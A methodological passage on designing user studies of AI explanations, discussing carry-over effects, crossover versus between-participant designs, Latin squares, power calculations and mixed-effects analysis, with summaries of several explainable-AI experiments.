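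Both kinds of update produced patterns with three randomly chosen features, so a newcomer should have found them about equally hard to learn. The difference between the groups therefore probably came from what the workers had learned earlier. This is good evidence that old mental models interfere with learning new ones, but it applies to explanation studies only by analogy, because Marvin gave no explanations and workers learned where it failed, not how it reached its answers. Workers also got feedback after every object, so they had a better chance of noticing the change than they would have had in a test without feedback.

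Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, changed an AI's explanations but showed everyone in an experiment the same predictions. Participants judged whether loan applicants would default, with the help of the AI's prediction and the two features that contributed most to it. After 15 applications, the researchers announced an update to the AI, and participants judged 15 more. After the update, the explanations named all, about half, or almost none of the features the old model would have named.

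In one experiment, with 394 people, the old explanations relied on details that most people consider irrelevant, such as the month the applicant opened a first credit account. When the new ones used sensible features such as income, satisfaction rose by 0.38 standard deviations relative to the group whose explanations stayed the same. In a second experiment, with 412 people, the explanations changed from sensible features to irrelevant ones, and satisfaction fell by 0.39. Neither change reliably affected how often people followed the AI's predictions. In a third experiment, 361 people answered questions about poisonous mushrooms, which few of them knew much about, and neither their ratings nor their reliance on the AI changed reliably.

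These ratings don't establish that seeing irrelevant explanations first shifted participants' standards and made sensible ones look better. The explanations in the second half did differ in how sensible they looked, so a newcomer might have given the same ratings. Another result is a better hint that participants were comparing the updated model with the old one. Among people who had understood the old model, those who thought the explanations had changed more also thought the updated model was more accurate, even though every group had seen the same predictions.

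The absence of an effect on reliance is weak evidence against carry-over. After the first half, only 27% to 29% of participants correctly answered all three questions about the old model's patterns, so most had little to carry over. Even those who answered all three did not reliably change how often they followed the AI. But they were judging loans, and a person can follow advice without using any rule about how the model produces it. A forward-simulation task, in which participants predict the model's output, might have given a different result.

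### Lessons that outlast an explanation

A direct test of carry-over varies what participants see first and keeps what they see second the same. Pesenti and colleagues did this in their second experiment and found almost no carry-over, but the face detector's mistakes had no pattern, so participants had no rule to carry over.

People keep what they learn from explanations of a model whose outputs follow patterns. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) recruited 607 laypeople to decide whether to invest money with borrowers, based on ten borrower traits such as patience and competitiveness. Participants made ten decisions alone, twenty with an AI's predictions and ten more alone. During the middle stage, one group also saw how much each trait had contributed to the prediction. These contributions came from LIME, which fits a simple model to small variations of the input.

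The explanations still influenced decisions after participants stopped seeing them. In the final stage, they increased the weight people put on competitiveness by 149% and on patience by 59%. Predictions without explanations caused no significant change. Both groups started out choosing correctly around 60% of the time. By the final stage, the group that had seen explanations chose correctly 56.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for the other group.

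But some lessons did not last. Participants had relied on agreeableness more than on any other trait, although according to the explanations it hardly mattered. They gave it less weight while the explanations were on the screen and returned to their old habit afterwards. For competitiveness and patience, the explanations had agreed with what participants already thought.

Bauer and colleagues tested this pattern more directly with 153 property experts, who stated how many euros per square metre they thought various features added to the price of a flat. The experts then priced flats in Frankfurt and Cologne with no help, with an AI's predictions, or with predictions and SHAP explanations. Afterwards they stated their beliefs again. The researchers treated each new belief as a weighted average:

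$$\text{new belief} = \alpha \times \text{old belief} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{explanation}$$

The average belief shifted by €299 in the group that saw explanations, compared with about €165 in each of the other groups. The explanations' effect was around 50% stronger when they matched an expert's view of whether a feature raised or lowered the price.

Finally, without help, each expert priced a flat in Chemnitz, a smaller eastern city with a very different housing market. The explanations for Frankfurt and Cologne had linked a high share of Green voters in the district to higher prices.

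| Share of Green voters in the Chemnitz district | No help | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | €4,752 | €5,141 | €3,140 |
| High | €5,231 | €4,600 | €6,092 |

The experts who had seen explanations apparently applied what they had learned to a city the model had not covered. The size of these differences is uncertain, because each average is based on a small number of individual answers, and the differences for districts with many Green voters were significant only at the 10% level. Even so, the direction of the differences is a reason for caution in studies that use two models.

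The experts' beliefs were about flats, not about the AI. Similarly, a participant who learns that the debt model penalises debt may conclude that people in debt really are bad borrowers. She then brings that conclusion to the tenure model, as she would any other prior belief. Telling her that the model has changed will not remove it, because she no longer thinks of it as a fact about the old model.

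If lessons that confirm participants' expectations last longer than surprising ones, the order of the methods also matters. Suppose method A mostly highlights features people already suspect matter, and method B highlights surprising ones. Participants will probably carry more from A into B than from B into A, and this asymmetry makes carry-over harder to estimate statistically.

People might continue to reason incorrectly after they stop seeing incorrect explanations. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be Fooled*, had 160 people sort pictures of buildings into Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. In the main task, three of the four groups saw labels from the language model GPT-4o, which were always correct. One of these groups saw only the labels, another also saw correct explanations, and the third also saw explanations that did not fit the labels. Everyone then classified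 six new pictures without help and described each style in writing. A language model scored the descriptions.

| Group | Correct in main task | Correct afterwards, without help | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Labels only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Labels and correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Labels and incorrect explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

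Spitzer and colleagues conclude that incorrect explanations damaged people's later performance and reasoning, but the evidence is suggestive at best. In the unaided test, people who had seen incorrect explanations scored 9 points lower than those who had seen correct ones, a gap that misses the usual 5% threshold (one-sided test, corrected $p = 0.085$). They scored only 2 points lower than people who had seen labels alone. The incorrect-explanation group's descriptions were significantly worse than the labels-only group's ($p = 0.046$), but not significantly worse than those of the other two groups.

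The study provides stronger evidence that people kept something useful. Without help, all three groups that had seen the AI's labels scored 12 to 21 points higher than the group that had not. Even people who had read the wrong reasons had learned from the right labels. Carry-over from a single condition can therefore include both good and bad lessons, and a later test score measures only their combined effect.

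The order of these experiments with borrowers, flats and buildings suits a test of carry-over, because the groups had different experiences first and then did the same task. But the later task came without any explanation, so the experiments show that participants retain what they learned, not how well they retain it when a second explanation contradicts it.

### Learning two systems in one session

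Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, taught people about two related systems in the same session. In one version, the systems predicted a patient's risk of diabetes and of heart disease from the same information. The explanations gave each feature a weight, and participants could multiply each weight by the patient's value and add up the results. Body mass index had a similar weight in both systems, but for heart disease, age counted 1.6 times as much, and average blood sugar counted 5.1 times less and in the opposite direction. Anyone who used the diabetes weights to predict heart disease would get the effect of blood sugar backwards.

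In interviews with 16 students, Wang and colleagues found that people with explanations for only one system tended to apply what they had learned about it to the other. One student did mental arithmetic for the second system with the first system's weights. Students who had separate explanations for both found them a burden to remember, and one expected to forget the differences after a while. In another 14 interviews, the systems used partly different features. One student copied the weights across by their position on the screen, even where the features did not match.

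Forgetting and confusion would have different effects in the loan study. If the participant forgets the debt model when she starts on the tenure model, she is nearly a newcomer. If she remembers its rule but not which model it belongs to, her predictions will mix the two models' rules.

Wang and colleagues measured this kind of mixture in online experiments with 400 and 222 people. They compared each prediction $p$ with the output of the explanation for the right system and with the output of the explanation for the other one:

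$$\log|p - y_{\text{other}}| - \log|p - y_{\text{right}}|$$

The score is positive when the prediction is closer to the right system than to the wrong one. For example, the heart-disease explanation might give a patient a risk of 30%, and the diabetes explanation 60%. A participant who is asked about heart disease and answers 50% is 10 points from the wrong system and 20 from the right one, so her score is $\log(10/20)$, or about −0.7. An ordinary accuracy score would include the 20-point error but not show that her answer was closer to the wrong system.

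Some participants saw an explanation of the second system that showed how each weight differed from the first system's. In the larger experiment, their answers were generally closest to the right system. When the two systems used partly different features, this explanation helped people avoid confusing the systems in the air pollution version, but did not help significantly in the health version.

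Another result from the larger experiment comes closest to showing one explanation interfering with another. Everyone saw the same explanations of the first system, but in the health version, how accurately people recalled that system's weights depended on which type of explanation they had seen for the second system ($p = 0.008$). The air-pollution version showed no such effect. The health result suggests that researchers cannot treat a participant's understanding of one explained system as independent of the other. It is not carry-over in the strict sense of an earlier condition affecting a later one, because questions about the two systems were randomly mixed. Wang and colleagues gave each person only one type of explanation for the second system so that people would not mix up different types.

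### Telling participants to start afresh

Telling participants that the second model is new and that they should forget the first is the simplest remedy, but psychological experiments suggest that it may not work. None of those experiments involved explanations of AI models.

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, studied whether people keep a belief after learning that its basis was false. In two experiments, with 60 high-school students and 144 undergraduates, participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and heard that they had done well or badly. The researchers then revealed that they had decided the feedback in advance, at random. Participants accepted this, but their opinion of their own ability still reflected the false feedback. So did the opinions of observers who had watched the whole procedure, including the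 correction.

People can also keep using misinformation to explain events after it has been corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994), people read a story about a warehouse fire that first mentioned flammable materials in a closet and later stated that the closet had been empty. Many still used the materials to explain the fire. Spitzer and colleagues' participants may have shown something like this effect, because they could open a correct description of each style at any time during the main task. The study does not establish how carefully they read it.

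Instructions to disregard information do not always work either. In mock-jury experiments, inadmissible evidence often affects participants' verdicts even after a judge has told them to ignore it. In the reading-comprehension study by González and colleagues, which is closer to the loan example, participants often gave the correct answer even though they had been told to predict the model's.

The comparison with a study of two loan models is imperfect, because Ross and colleagues' participants had to give up a belief based on fake evidence, whereas the loan participant learned something true about the debt model. She only has to stop applying it to the tenure model. That might be easier, since people learn different rules for different card games. It might also be harder, because the old rule still gives the right answer on 14 of 20 applications and she has little reason to doubt it.

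A better warning might help. Ross and colleagues found that false beliefs about one's own ability generally disappeared when the debriefing also explained how such beliefs persist. In the loan study, researchers could tell participants that people tend to keep using the first rule they learned, and show them an application that the debt model rejects and the tenure model approves. The researchers would still need to check whether this worked, for example by comparing participants with newcomers on the six applications where the models disagree.

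## Testing the same people twice or different people once

The surest way to avoid carry-over is a between-participant design, in which each person uses only one method. This needs many more people than a crossover, in which everyone uses both methods, half starting with method A and half with method B.

### What a crossover estimates

Let $t_A$ and $t_B$ be the effects of the two methods on a participant's score, $p$ the period effect, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ the carry-over from each method into the second half. The table gives the expected scores without ability, which is the same in both groups on average.

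| Order | First half | Second half | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A then B | $t_A$ | $t_B + p + c_A$ | $(t_A - t_B) - p - c_A$ |
| B then A | $t_B$ | $t_A + p + c_B$ | $(t_A - t_B) + p + c_B$ |

The usual estimate is the average of the two differences in the last column:

$$(t_A - t_B) - \frac{c_A - c_B}{2}$$

Counterbalancing means varying the order so that each method comes first equally often. Its purpose is to cancel out the period effect, which helps B in one order and A in the other. Carry-over cancels out only if both methods leave the same amount of it, and changing the order does not make those amounts equal.

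Suppose method A adds 4 points and method B adds 2, so the true difference is 2. If both methods explain the same classifier, people who start with A might carry 3 points' worth of knowledge into the second half, and people who start with B might carry 1. The crossover estimate would then be 1. If the second half uses a different classifier and the old rule misleads people, the carry-over might be −3 points after A and −1 after B, and the estimate would be 3. A crossover can therefore underestimate or overestimate the difference, and the better explanation is likely to cause more carry-over.

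Researchers should average the differences within each order, then average the two results. If 60 people start with A and 40 with B, pooling all 100 differences leaves a fifth of the period effect in the result. *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (Shi and Ye, 2023) shows that the pooled average is biased when researchers assign unequal numbers of people to the two orders.

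### How many people each design needs

Assume for now that nothing carries over. Let each score have variance $\sigma^2$, and let $r$ be the correlation between one person's score with A and the same person's score with B. A between-participant study with $N$ people, half of them in each group, estimates the difference with variance $4\sigma^2/N$. In a crossover with $n$ people, each person's difference has variance $2\sigma^2(1-r)$, so the average has variance $2\sigma^2(1-r)/n$. The two designs are equally precise when

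$$\frac{N}{n} = \frac{2}{1-r}$$

The 2 is there because each person in the crossover supplies two scores. The $1-r$ reflects the removal of stable differences between people.

| Correlation $r$ | People needed in a between-participant study for each person in a crossover |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.9 | 20 |

At $r = 0.5$, a crossover with 40 people is as precise as a between-participant study with 160.

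This ratio somewhat overstates the crossover's advantage, because crossover participants answer twice as many questions. In a session of the same length, a between-participant study could give each person more applications with one method, which would make each score less noisy. If $r$ comes only from stable ability, the ratio then falls to $(1+r)/(1-r)$, or 3 instead of 4 at $r = 0.5$.

Unequal carry-over reduces the advantage further. Suppose the true difference is 2 points, scores have a standard deviation of 4, $r$ is 0.5 and researchers can recruit 40 people. The next table shows each design's power, the chance of a statistically significant result when there is a real difference.

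| Carry-over difference, $c_A - c_B$ | Expected estimate in the crossover | Power of the crossover | Power with different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 89% | 35% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 66% | 35% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 35% | 35% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 12% | 35% |

The crossover loses its advantage once carry-over hides half of the true difference. Shi and Ye derive the same threshold for $r = 0.5$, and thresholds of 41% for $r = 0.3$ and 61% for $r = 0.7$. They consider small carry-over plausible in many medical trials. It is harder to assume in studies of explanations, which are supposed to have lasting effects.

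The threshold also concerns only the chance of detecting a difference. Even where the two designs have equal power, the crossover's estimate is half the true size. A researcher who wants an accurate estimate can compare the typical total error of each design, counting both noise and bias. The two are equal when the bias is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1+r)}{n}}$$

where both designs use $n$ people. With the same numbers as before, this is 1.1 points for 40 people but only 0.35 points for 400. A crossover is therefore easier to defend with twenty radiologists than with a thousand crowd workers.

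### Why tests for carry-over have little power

Researchers can test for unequal carry-over by adding up each person's two scores and comparing the totals between the two orders. In the first table, the total is $t_A + t_B + p + c_A$ for people who start with A and $t_A + t_B + p + c_B$ for people who start with B, so the totals differ by $c_A - c_B$.

This test is weak because it adds each person's two scores, which doubles the effect of ability, while the crossover's estimate subtracts them, which cancels it. The standard error of the test is $2\sqrt{(1+r)/(1-r)}$ times that of the crossover's estimate, or about 3.5 times at $r = 0.5$. In the 40-person study, the test would detect a carry-over difference of 2 points only 15% of the time. If the methods were equally good, the same carry-over would produce a significant but false difference between them about 35% of the time. A non-significant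 test is therefore only weak evidence that carry-over has not biased the comparison.

Grizzle proposed in 1965 that researchers run the carry-over test first and, if it is significant, analyse only the first half. Shi and Ye cite Freeman's 1989 criticism that this procedure has low power and can increase false positives in the final comparison. False positives can increase because chance differences between the groups affect both the test and the first-half comparison. If the people who start with A are more able by chance, their totals are higher, which looks like carry-over, and their first-half scores are higher too, which looks like a benefit of A. At $r = 0.5$, the two results have a correlation of 0.87. Researchers would therefore analyse only the first half in the samples where chance had distorted it most.

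Li, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, also warn that the procedure gives biased estimates. They report the alternative view of Senn and others that researchers should use a crossover only when carry-over is likely to be minimal, and then analyse the data as if there were no carry-over.

Adding a carry-over term to the statistical model does not solve the problem. If researchers correct the crossover's estimate by half the difference in totals between the two order groups, the second-half scores cancel and only the first-half comparison remains. In the simulations in *A note on misspecification in general linear models with correlated errors*, a model with a carry-over term likewise had no more power than a simple test on the first half.

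It is better to plan an analysis of the first half in advance and report it whatever the other results show. This first-block analysis treats the crossover as a between-participant study, using only the data collected before participants switch conditions. Nothing can carry over, but at $r = 0.5$ the standard error is twice as large as in the full crossover.

Researchers can also compare the difference between A and B in the first half with the difference in the second, which is expected to be $(t_A - t_B) - (c_A - c_B)$. Shi and Ye did this for an HIV-prevention trial in which 247 adolescent girls and young women used a monthly ring for six months and daily pills for another six. The share who used the product consistently was 7.6 percentage points higher for the ring in the first half and 8.4 points higher in the second. Shi and Ye concluded that any carry-over of habits was unlikely to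 change the result much.

### A crossover with and without written explanations

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested whether a written explanation helps people understand charts and heatmaps that explain a model. They used seven of these visualisations, including a SHAP chart of a patient's mortality risk and a heatmap of a faulty circuit board. The 128 participants saw all seven twice, once without a text and once with a text by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model. Half of the participants had the texts in the first block and half in the second. After each visualisation, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with "I understand how the model works" and with a statement about trusting its prediction.

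| Gain from the text | Both blocks | First block only | 95% interval for first block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated understanding | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.11 to 0.59 |
| Rated trust | 0.26 | 0.10 | −0.13 to 0.32 |

The gain in understanding was the same in the first block as in the whole study, but the gain in trust was much smaller in the first block and not distinguishable from zero. Truss and colleagues attribute this to lower precision, since the first-block interval includes the whole-study estimate of 0.26. They acknowledge that their evidence on trust depends on the within-participant comparison.

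Carry-over could also have produced the result for trust. The full estimate is roughly the average of the two blocks, so the gain in the second block must have been about 0.4. According to the published averages, people who saw the visualisations without texts in the first block rated their trust at 3.83, while people who had the texts first and then lost them rated it at about 3.69. The second group may have given the plain visualisations lower ratings because they knew what was missing.

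However, the evidence for this is weak. The full and first-block estimates of trust differ by 0.16, and their published standard errors imply a standard error of about 0.10 for that difference, so it could easily be due to chance. Among the 75 participants who passed all three attention checks, the gain in trust was 0.28 in the first block, the same as over both blocks.

### What the gap between orders can show

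Rated understanding rose by 0.455 among people who got the texts in the second block, but by only 0.247 among people who got them in the first. Truss and colleagues interpret this as a learning effect, in which people who first tried to read the visualisations unaided gained more from the texts. But a general rise in ratings from the first block to the second would have the same result. If the texts add 0.351 and the second block adds 0.104 whatever people see, the expected gains are

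$$0.351 + 0.104 = 0.455 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.351 - 0.104 = 0.247$$

A period effect of 0.104 therefore reproduces the gap exactly, without any carry-over. Such an effect could arise if participants became more comfortable with the visualisations or the rating scale.

Even if carry-over had caused the gap between the two orders, we could not tell from the gap whether the estimate was biased. In the notation used earlier, the gap is $2p + c_A + c_B$, while the bias depends on $c_A - c_B$. If each condition had a carry-over of 0.104, this would produce the same gap, and the estimate of 0.351 would still be right. If the same total carry-over came only from the texts, the true gain would be 0.455, and if it came only from the plain visualisations, the true gain would be 0.247.

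The gap of 0.208 between the two orders may be due to chance. Truss and colleagues report that it is significant ($p = 0.012$), but their model assumes the texts help everybody equally. Their separate standard errors for the two orders, 0.086 and 0.099, do not depend on that assumption and imply a standard error of 0.13 for the gap, which gives $p \approx 0.11$.

The first-block result is better evidence about bias because carry-over cannot affect it. For understanding, it almost exactly matches the full estimate, but the standard errors allow for a bias of about 0.2 in either direction. Opposite kinds of carry-over may also have cancelled out. People who remembered a text would have found its visualisation easier to understand when they saw it again without the text, which would shrink the gain, while disappointment at losing the texts would increase the gain. An earlier run with 63 people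 and texts by the older GPT-4o found similar gains of 0.43 and 0.30, but it used the same design, so any bias from carry-over would be in those results too.

The two designs can give different results partly because participants who see several explanations can compare them. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) tested how several styles of explanation affected whether people thought automated decisions, such as those about loans, were just. The style generally made no significant difference when each person saw only one, but it had a significant effect on every question when people saw several styles for the same decision. The greater precision of testing the same people repeatedly probably explains part of this, but people also judge an explanation differently when they can see an alternative. Case-based explanations, which refer to a similar past case, had the most consistent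 negative effect when people saw them alongside other styles.

A between-participant design is closer to the situation of a rejected loan applicant, who usually gets one explanation and has nothing to compare it with. A bank choosing between two methods will look at both, so the comparison people make in a crossover is part of what the researchers want to study.

### Repeated testing of a few researchers

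*Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (Lage, Ross and colleagues, 2018) used both designs to look for models that people could follow quickly. Participants saw a decision tree, which reaches its output through a series of branching questions, and predicted its output for a given case. The researchers timed each prediction.

Lage and colleagues began with crowd workers, each of whom saw one tree. In the pilot studies, 33 people took 31.6 seconds on average with the first tree, and 24 people took 30.9 seconds with a second tree that needed more steps to reach an answer. The standard errors were 3.0 and 2.3 seconds, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −7 to 8 seconds. They estimated that one full search for a good tree would cost around $1,000 with samples of this size, and the results would still have been very noisy.

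They then repeatedly tested a small group of machine-learning graduate students and postdocs, seven for trees about income and nine for trees about mushrooms. Each took short quizzes on ten trees, followed by two more for comparison. Their response times varied much less, although the differences between trees were still not statistically significant. These participants also knew more about such models than most crowd workers and were probably more patient, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop in variation came from testing the same people repeatedly.

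This version of the study had no counterbalancing. The search used the results from earlier trees to choose each new one, so all participants saw the trees in the same order. Response times fell as the search went on, which could mean that the search was finding better trees or that participants were getting faster with practice. To check, Lage and colleagues had one person take the same quiz ten times. That person was only about 2 seconds faster by the end, a small change compared with the differences between trees.

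This is useful evidence about practice effects, though it comes from a single person. It can't show whether remembering a different model interferes with reading a new one, because the tree never changed and what the person remembered was still correct. If a participant has seen several income trees that split first on education, and the next splits first on marital status, she may lose a few seconds looking for the familiar branch. That delay would make the new tree seem harder to read.

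Practice on earlier trees could also make later ones easier to read. The search used the results to predict which untested trees would be quick to read, assuming that similar trees take similar times. It may therefore have favoured trees that resembled ones participants had already learned to read quickly. Participants could see the whole tree while they answered, so they needed memory less than people in the loan study did, but that does not rule out either effect. Showing a second group the same trees in reverse order would have been a better check.

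### More than two methods

Three methods can be ordered in 6 ways, four in 24, and five in 120. Most studies don't have enough people to use every order. A Latin square needs only as many orders as there are methods, and each method appears once in every position. The table shows two Latin squares for four methods.

| Group | Simple square | Balanced square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | A, B, D, C |
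| 2 | B, C, D, A | B, C, A, D |
| 3 | C, D, A, B | C, D, B, A |
| 4 | D, A, B, C | D, A, C, B |

Both squares remove a period effect, because every method comes first, second, third and last equally often. But in the simple square, B comes straight after A in three groups and never straight after C or D. In the balanced square, each method comes straight after every other method exactly once. *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials* defines balance as each treatment immediately preceding every other treatment equally often.

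Suppose A adds 2 points to whatever method comes next, and the other methods have no carry-over effect. In the simple square, B's average rises by 1.5 points, which gives it a false lead over every other method. In the balanced square, the averages for B, C and D each rise by 0.5. A still looks half a point worse than it should relative to them, but the comparisons among B, C and D are fair. With $k$ methods in a balanced square, the bias in B's lead over A is $(c_A - c_B)/k$, where $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the points that A and B add to the next method, so the bias shrinks but does not disappear.

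A balanced square with at least three methods also lets researchers estimate carry-over separately from the methods' own effects, which a two-method crossover does not. With three methods, balance requires all six orders. The estimate assumes that a method's carry-over is the same size whatever method comes next, and that it affects only that next method. Neither assumption fits learning very well. Someone who learned from method A that the loan classifier rejects people with debt will still know it two methods later, and knowing it will help her more if the next explanation is poor.

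If each group also repeats its last method, as in A, B, D, C, C, every method follows itself as often as it follows each of the others. This strongly balanced design gives more information about carry-over, but it makes the session longer and more tiring. In an explanation study, it may be better to give each person only two of the four methods and recruit more people.

### Models for repeated answers

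An analysis of a crossover has to take into account that answers from the same person are related. The simplest way is to calculate one average difference per person and test whether these differences average zero. Researchers who also want to account for individual items, such as loan applications or visualisations, can use a mixed-effects model:

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X + \beta_2\,\text{Block} + \beta_3\,\text{Order} + (u_i + v_i X) + (w_k + z_k X) + e$$

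$X$ is 1 for answers with the explanation and 0 for answers without it, so $\beta_1$ is the average benefit. The terms in brackets are random effects, which treat the people and items as samples from larger populations. For participant $i$, $u_i$ is the difference between their general score and the average, and $v_i$ is the difference between their benefit and the average benefit. The terms $w_k$ and $z_k$ are the corresponding differences for item $k$. If the answers are right or wrong instead of ratings, the model predicts the log-odds of a correct answer.

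Leaving out $v_i$ makes a result look more certain than it is. Truss and colleagues left it out of their main analysis and included it only as a check. Adding it raised the standard errors by about 60%, from 0.041 to 0.066 for understanding and from 0.036 to 0.059 for trust. Both gains remained significant. The benefit for understanding varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.49, which is larger than the average benefit, and about a quarter of participants gave lower ratings with the texts.

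These standard errors also provide a check on the sample-size formula. For understanding, the standard error was 0.121 in the first block and 0.066 in the full crossover. The squared ratio of the two is 3.4, so a between-participant study would have needed about 3.4 times as many people for the same precision. That corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.4 between a person's ratings in the two conditions.

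Leaving out $z_k$ limits the conclusion to the items in the study. Suppose the benefit of method A in the loan study varies between applications with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and everybody sees the same 20 applications. The choice of applications then adds $10/\sqrt{20}$, or 2.2 points, to the standard error, however many people take part. Drawing a different set of applications for each person from a larger pool reduces this error. In the study by Truss and colleagues, the gain in understanding ranged from 0.19 to 0.53 across the seven visualisations. This variation was not significantly greater than chance would produce, but a study with only seven items is unlikely to detect such variation.

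Sample-size formulas leave out most of these complications, so estimating power by simulation is safer. Researchers choose plausible values for every term, generate artificial answers for, say, 60 people and 20 applications, and analyse them exactly as they plan to analyse the real data. They repeat this a few thousand times and count how often the result is significant. They should also run the simulation with unequal carry-over and no true difference between the methods, to see how often the study would wrongly favour one of them.

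Shi and Ye used 500 simulated patients to compare the power of a full crossover with that of its first half alone. With carry-over of 0.1, the crossover had more power only when the treatment effect was above 0.2. With carry-over of 0.3, the first half alone had more power for every effect they tried, up to 0.5.

Adjusting for traits measured before the trial may also make between-participant studies more efficient. In their calculations, adjusting for three such traits reduced the variance of the between-participant estimate from 16 to 4. The crossover's variance fell only from 3 to 2, because comparing people with themselves had already removed most of the differences between them. Those traits were unusually informative by construction, but a short pre-test could serve the same purpose in the loan study. Participants might predict the outputs of an unrelated classifier before the researchers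 assign them to a method.

### How often researchers use each design

Most studies in the survey by Rong and colleagues were between-participant. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) covers 68 studies of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier. Almost half of these studies used a mixed design, 22% were purely between-participant and another 22% were purely within-participant. The design was unclear in four studies.

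A study can be called "mixed" whether or not carry-over between types of explanation is a concern. It could show each person one type of heatmap and vary only whether the classifier is right, or it could show each person several types. Both designs would be mixed if another factor varied between groups, but only in the second could one type of heatmap affect responses to the next.

Rong and colleagues advise researchers to prevent order and learning effects in within-participant studies, but counterbalancing alone does not prevent them. Reporting is also weak. Müller found that only 53% of the saliency-map studies reported a statistical analysis of people's performance.

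Medical researchers have used crossovers for much longer, and their reports often have similar gaps. Li and colleagues examined 83 crossover trials of glaucoma treatments and found that 72% presented their results as if different patients had received each treatment. Only 17% tried to account for carry-over in the analysis, and only 19% reported the first period separately. For a two-method crossover, readers need the average for each method in each period, with its standard error, so that they can compare the methods using the first period alone.

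## Comparison tasks and controls that reduce bias

Participants can correctly predict a model's output without learning from the explanation how the model works. Their own judgment of an applicant may match the output, the explanation may reveal it, or they may do better only because it is their second attempt. Several studies use tasks and control groups that rule out some of these possibilities.

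### Predicting before and after explanations

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five explanation methods on small neural networks. Some of the networks labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and others predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The forward-simulation test had four steps:

1. Participants studied 16 inputs with the correct labels and the model's outputs, but no explanations.
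2. They predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

The score for an explanation method was the change in accuracy from step 2 to step 4.

Explanations appeared only with the examples, not with the inputs for which participants had to predict the model's output, because some explanations would have given the answer away. LIME's display, for instance, included the model's predicted output. Other clues are harder to spot. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) describes how a system trained to help someone predict labels could learn to produce a full stop for positive examples and a comma for negative ones.

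Hase and Bansal also chose inputs so that the model was right on half of them in each class. Anyone who always gave the true label when predicting the model's output would score 50%. Some later studies lack this safeguard. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), the models classified 80% to 90% of the test texts correctly.

Participants had to answer every question. Suppose a participant learns from a loan explanation only that the classifier refuses applicants with three previous defaults. If she could skip questions, she might answer two out of 20, get both right and score 100%.

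In the counterfactual-simulation test, participants also made predictions in two rounds, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. They saw the original input's true label in both rounds. Half of the edits to the inputs changed the model's output.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Ten took a second test with another dataset and method. After exclusions, 39 tests and 2,166 responses remained. LIME showed participants a weighted list of features, and Anchor showed them a rule that nearly always leads to the same output. The prototype method showed a similar known case. The decision-boundary method edited the input step by step until the output changed, and the composite method combined the other four. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

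| Method | Film reviews | Income data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototypes | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only LIME's 11-point change on the income data ($p = 0.014$) and the prototypes' 9.5-point change in the counterfactual test ($p = 0.032$) were statistically significant. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95% intervals that extend about 9 points either way. The table contains 20 comparisons, and about one would reach the 5% threshold by chance. Participants' ratings of the explanations could not replace the test, because Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better when they rated an explanation more highly.

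### Explanations that always come second

Hase and Bansal attributed any improvement in the second round to the explanations alone. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) objected that participants always saw the explanations second, so the result could include a learning effect. By the second round, participants had studied the same examples twice and already attempted the same questions.

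Participants in Colin and colleagues' study improved even without explanations. They predicted the outputs of image classifiers in three short sessions. Between the first and second sessions, accuracy in the groups without explanations rose by 10.5, 6.7 and 3.4 points on the three tasks. The largest gain is close to LIME's 11 points. The comparison is imperfect because these participants studied new examples before the second test, whereas Hase and Bansal's participants returned to the earlier examples.

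Practice does less damage when researchers compare explanation methods with each other, because an effect of the same size under every method cancels out.

On the income data, LIME's gain was 8 points larger than the average gain from the other four methods. A practice effect common to all five methods cannot explain this difference. But with only about four tests for each method and dataset, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −2 to 18 points, so the comparison is too noisy to show that LIME was better.

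In the counterfactual test, accuracy rose with all five methods, by 6 points on average, which is consistent with a practice effect. The gain with prototypes was only 3.5 points above that average, and prototypes came with their own classifier, which participants may have found easier to predict. However, the average change was almost zero in the forward test, where participants also had a second attempt. Explanations may instead help more when people can see them next to the question, as Hase and Bansal suggest for prototypes.

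The practice effect may still have differed between methods. Participants read the explanations at their own pace, so longer ones could have made them spend more time on the examples.

Researchers can estimate the practice effect with a control group that goes through both rounds without explanations. They can then subtract that group's improvement from the improvement in the other groups. Reversing the order for half of the participants would not solve the problem, because it would introduce carry-over.

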